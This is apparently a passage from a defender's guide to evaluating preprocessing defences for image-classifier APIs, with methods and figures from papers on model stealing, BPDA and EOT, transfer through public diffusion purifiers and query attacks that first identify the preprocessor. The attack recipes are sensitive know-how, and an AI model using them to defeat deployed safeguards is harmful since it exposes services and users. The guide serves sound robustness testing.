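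The defender sends each unaltered image to the target model with and without the defence. Rejecting an image as suspicious counts as an error, because an honest user gets no answer. A randomised defence needs several runs per image.

The undefended model should face the same attacks, since a defence can make a model less robust. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) carefully retested defences that run an optimisation for every input. None was significantly more robust than a fixed defence, and some weakened the model while also taking more computing time. AMRM-Pure, a later method, also runs an optimisation for every input.

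### Attacks with stolen copies

The attacker in this step should steal the defended API, including the preprocessor. The test should include copies made with different stealing methods, because DBMA's robustness depended heavily on which method the attacker used. This dependence did not appear in the undefended results that Nayak and colleagues report, where PGD with an AlexNet copy left accuracy at about 2% with all three methods.

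The test should combine at least two model-stealing methods with several architectures, including one larger than the defender's surrogate, and use both PGD and AutoAttack.

Stealing copies of the defended model is the expensive part of the test, at roughly $8,100 per copy with DFMS-HL. To reduce this cost, the defender can put the preprocessor in front of their own surrogate and steal copies of that combination, which takes no API queries. The defender then sends only the adversarial images to the real API. Testing three architectures, three stealing methods and two attacks on 1,000 images takes 18,000 queries, or about $18. This test may understate the danger because its copies imitate the surrogate rather than the target model.

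### Attacks through a copy of the preprocessor

The defender has the exact preprocessor P and a surrogate S, so they can compute gradients through S(P(x)). If P is a filter such as JPEG or rounding, they can do this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Testing a diffusion purifier with BPDA can greatly overstate its robustness. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, an attack with BPDA and EOT fooled a classifier behind DiffPure on 15.8% of images at 4/255. Using gradients through a simplified purifier instead raised the success rate to 63.6%. A tester who stopped at BPDA would have reported a robust accuracy of 84.2% instead of 36.4%.

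Attacks on random preprocessors usually use EOT to average over the randomness, but this is not always necessary, because an attack that takes many steps already does some of that averaging. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, retested five random defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT. Without it, attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images, mostly by taking smaller steps or more of them. Breaking one defence took only 200 gradient calculations per image, compared with 30,000 in the original attack.

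EOT becomes useful when there is a lot of randomness. Gao and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier that used Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 choose a particular wrong label. With 1,000 gradient calculations per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images using 100 steps with ten noise draws each, and on 34.8% using 1,000 steps with one draw each. A tester should try both ways of dividing the same number of gradient calculations.

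### What random preprocessing costs

A random preprocessor can appear to improve robustness simply by making the model less accurate. Gao and colleagues show this with a picture that consists of a single number. It averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers "cat" when the number is above zero. Suppose the attacker can move the number by 0.5, and the defence adds a random amount with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Their formulas then give:

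| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, model unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, model retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Many papers report only the last column, which leaves out images that the model already got wrong. The random shift helps by that measure, but the model gets more attacked images wrong with it than with no defence. Retraining recovers some of the lost accuracy but reduces the apparent gain. Adding voting then gives exactly the same results as the undefended model.

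The same thing happened with BaRT, which applies a random series of transformations to each image. Gao and colleagues tested it with up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After they retrained the classifier on transformed images, its clean accuracy rose above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

An API customer cannot retrain the target model to handle the random changes, so the customer has to accept any loss of clean accuracy they cause. If the model already handles the changes well, they probably add little protection. Randomness does make finding adversarial examples harder for an attacker who can send only a few queries and doesn't know the transformations. These results don't settle how well diffusion purifiers work, because purifiers do more than add randomness.

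### One public purifier against eight others

An attacker who cannot get the defender's preprocessor may be able to download something similar. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this in July 2026, using eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. Three used simple filters or compression, and five used diffusion models.

The attacker had the ResNet-50's weights and a public diffusion purifier that ran DDIM for only three steps. The attacker used PGD against the two together, with a budget of 4/255, 40 steps and five draws per step, which took 2.3 minutes per image. The team then sent the finished images through the eight target purifiers, with no queries or adjustments beforehand.

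The table shows how often the classifier was wrong on 500 photographs. In the last column, the attacker's stand-in is a simple averaging filter instead of the diffusion purifier.

| Target purifier | Before any attack | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through the diffusion purifier | PGD through the averaging filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
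| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% | 9.8% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |
| No purifier | 0.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 51.4% |

The overall success rate of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier. Across the eight purifiers alone, the average is 79.5%. Both figures also count mistakes that the purifiers caused before any attack, which averaged 7.3%. Neither correction changes the conclusion much, since PGD on the classifier alone succeeded only 16.5% of the time across the same eight purifiers.

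At 8/255, the attack succeeded on at least 97% of images for every purifier, and at 16/255 it always succeeded. A stronger attack would probably succeed more often at 4/255. Averaging ten draws per step instead of five raised success against DiffPure from 63.6% to 67.4%, though each image then took 21 minutes.

#### Why the choice of stand-in matters

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested where the purifiers remain vulnerable by adding random patterns to images and recording which pixels still varied with the pattern after purification. The sensitive areas overlapped for every pair of purifiers, but the weaker purifiers left many more pixels sensitive. An attack designed against an averaging filter can therefore rely on pixels where DiffPure would remove the perturbation, while an attack designed against a diffusion purifier has to use pixels where the perturbation survives stronger cleaning,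 and at most of those it survives weaker cleaning too.

This explains why the averaging filter worked so badly as a stand-in for DiffPure. It also suggests that a tester should start with the strongest public purifier, even when the defence is only JPEG.

#### What happens when the classifier is hidden

In all the purifier tests, the team gave the attacker the target's exact classifier to isolate the effect of changing the purifier. The poor results with the averaging filter show that sharing a classifier is not enough to make an attack transfer. But someone attacking an API has only a stolen copy of the target model, and the study did not test that case.

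Its other experiments suggest that hiding the classifier makes attacks much less successful. Without purifiers, adversarial examples made with PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time on average at 4/255. The best of six attacks designed to transfer reached 14.3%. PGD examples transferred between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded 0.4% of the time in one direction and 5.6% in the other.

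Vision-language models gave similar results. The team tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model, with different image encoders by asking it questions about pictures. Attacks on the ordinary CLIP encoder fooled versions with adversarially trained encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks on one adversarially trained encoder fooled the others 6% to 12% of the time, not far below the 13% to 14% for direct attacks.

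The 80% figure is therefore closest to the risk for a service built on a public classifier or one whose model an attacker has copied very accurately. For other services, the defender should put the public purifier in front of each stolen copy from the earlier step and measure the result.

### How far secrecy helps

Keeping the purifier's name and settings secret gives little protection if the attacker has a good copy of the classifier, because the same images worked against all eight purifiers. Choosing a purifier at random for each request would not help much either, since the attack would still succeed 79.5% of the time on average.

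Magika, Google's file-type detector, reads only selected bytes of each file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a version that reads bytes from different positions, unknown to the attacker. Fewer attacks developed against the public version worked on this one, but nearly all succeeded once their perturbations were larger than those used in training.

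Keeping details of the system secret, particularly the target model's weights, is still worthwhile because it hinders attackers. But a test shouldn't depend on secrecy, so it should include results against an attacker who knows the preprocessor.

### Query attacks that first identify the preprocessor

An attacker can also work out an ordinary preprocessor from the API's labels. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, do it by guessing and checking:

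1. Take two images with different labels and search between them for a pair that differs by one step out of 255 in a single pixel but still gets different labels. This takes about 40 queries. Both images now lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any change reaching the model is likely to flip one of the labels.
2. Guess a preprocessor, such as "crops the picture to 224 pixels".
3. Alter both images in a way that this preprocessor would completely undo. For a crop, this means changing only the pixels it would cut off.
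4. Send the altered images. If both labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right. If one flips, the guess is wrong.

On models hosted by Hugging Face, a public model library, the method took an average of 52 queries to identify a crop and 70 to identify a JPEG quality setting. Identifying the image size took 49 queries when the size was a common one and 632 when it could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels. At $1 per 1,000 queries, each of these costs under a dollar on average, and the attacker can reuse the result for every later image.

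An attacker who knows the preprocessor can avoid wasting queries on changes that never reach the model. If the preprocessor crops or resizes, the attacker searches for an adversarial version of the small image that the model receives, then calculates the smallest change to the large image that produces that version. If it applies JPEG compression or rounding, the attacker runs each query through the preprocessor before sending it, so the search uses only patterns that survive.

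The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the change that HopSkipJump needed to fool a ResNet-18. A smaller change means a stronger attack. Without a preprocessor, the average was 3.6.

| Preprocessor | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
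| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned compression (hyperprior model) | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| SwinIR, a learned denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

JPEG compression seems to more than double the change needed to fool the classifier when the attacker doesn't know about the compression. An attacker who does know can fool the system with JPEG more easily than the classifier alone, perhaps because compression has already moved many images closer to a wrong answer. More queries do not make up for not knowing about the defense. With QEBA, another label-only attack, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware version never caught up with the informed one.

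The learned preprocessors kept more of their effect. They are also harder to identify, because an attacker who guesses and checks can find only preprocessors on their list, which would not include a privately trained repair network. Random preprocessors would complicate the check too, because labels near the boundary would flip even when the input stayed the same. Sitawarin and colleagues did not try to identify learned or random preprocessors.

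Real services often chain several steps, and the method can identify them one at a time. For a chain of resizing, cropping and JPEG compression, knowing the steps nearly halved the change QEBA needed to produce a chosen wrong label, from 283 to 154. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) similarly reports that most defences built into the resizing step failed when the attacker targeted the resizing and the classifier together.

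A defender's query test should include one label-only attack that accounts for the preprocessor and, if the API returns scores, at least one score-based attack. The attack's settings need tuning for each preprocessor. Sitawarin and colleagues found that good settings usually reduced the image change needed to fool the model by a factor of about 1.5, and by 15 in one case. Running one attack on 200 images, with 1,000 queries each, costs about $200.

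The evaluation should include one run with duplicate detection and account limits off, so that they don't hide a weak preprocessor, and another with them on. The second run should count the queries that the service would have flagged as well as the total. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argues that the total alone is a poor measure of how practical an attack is when a service penalises suspicious queries. The second run should also include an attack that adapts to rejections, such as OARS.

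### Signs of a misleading test

A high robust accuracy may only mean that the attack failed to find perturbations that exist. Athalye and colleagues describe patterns that give such a failure away:

- More attack steps do not help. Success should rise with the number of steps and then level off. If one step works as well as 100, the gradients are probably not pointing anywhere useful.
- An unlimited budget does not reach full success. An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can replace a cat with a dog, so robust accuracy should fall to zero.
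- Query attacks beat gradient attacks. Someone with gradients has more information and should do at least as well.
- Random changes within the budget fool the model on images where the gradient attack failed.

These checks work only where the tester has gradients through the whole system, so the defender should run them on the surrogate with the preprocessor in front. They don't apply directly to attacks built on stolen copies. If the copy is poor, a transfer attack may fail even at a large budget, and a query attack on the real API may outperform it.

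Evaluators can also test the attack itself on a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the model slightly so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget. If an attack misses many of these, its failures on the real system are little evidence of robustness.

### Counting the results

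Separate averages for each attack can understate their combined effect. If three attacks each fool the model on 40 of 100 images, each leaves 60% accuracy. If they all succeed on the same 40 images, combined accuracy is also 60%. If they overlap less, it is lower and could be zero. The defender should therefore count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. This measures robustness against an attacker who can submit several versions of the same image.

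A random defence can misclassify an image even without an attack, and repeated attempts make at least one such mistake more likely. If a defence gets an unaltered image wrong on 5% of draws, it will make at least one mistake in ten draws about 40% of the time. The tester should therefore send each unaltered image as many times as its attacked version and report both results.

The number of images limits the precision. With 1,000 attacked images and a robust accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is

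1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031,

or about three percentage points either way. With 200 images it is about seven points. If no attack succeeds on any of 300 images, the true success rate could still be around 1%.

Comparisons between two defences are more precise when both are tested on the same original images. Suppose the defences give different results on 100 of 1,000 images, and defence A is right on 60 of those and defence B on 40. A's accuracy is two percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about two points. With separate sets of images and accuracies near 50%, the margin would be more than four points.

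These margins account only for chance in which images were tested. They don't account for a weak attack or differences between training runs. Synthetic test images may also be unrepresentative in ways a larger sample would not fix.

### Reporting checklist

- The type and size of the perturbation budget, and the point in the system where it applies
- What the attacker knows and has, including any weights
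- The source of the test images and labels, and whether the defender also used them for tuning
- Clean accuracy with and without the defence, counting rejected images as errors
- The stealing methods, architectures and number of queries behind each stolen copy
- The attacks through the exact preprocessor and through a public one, with steps and draws
- The query attacks, with total and flagged queries
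- Robust accuracy over all images, for each attack and for the worst result per image, with margins of error
- The undefended model's results under the same attacks
- The checks for misleading gradients, including any that failed
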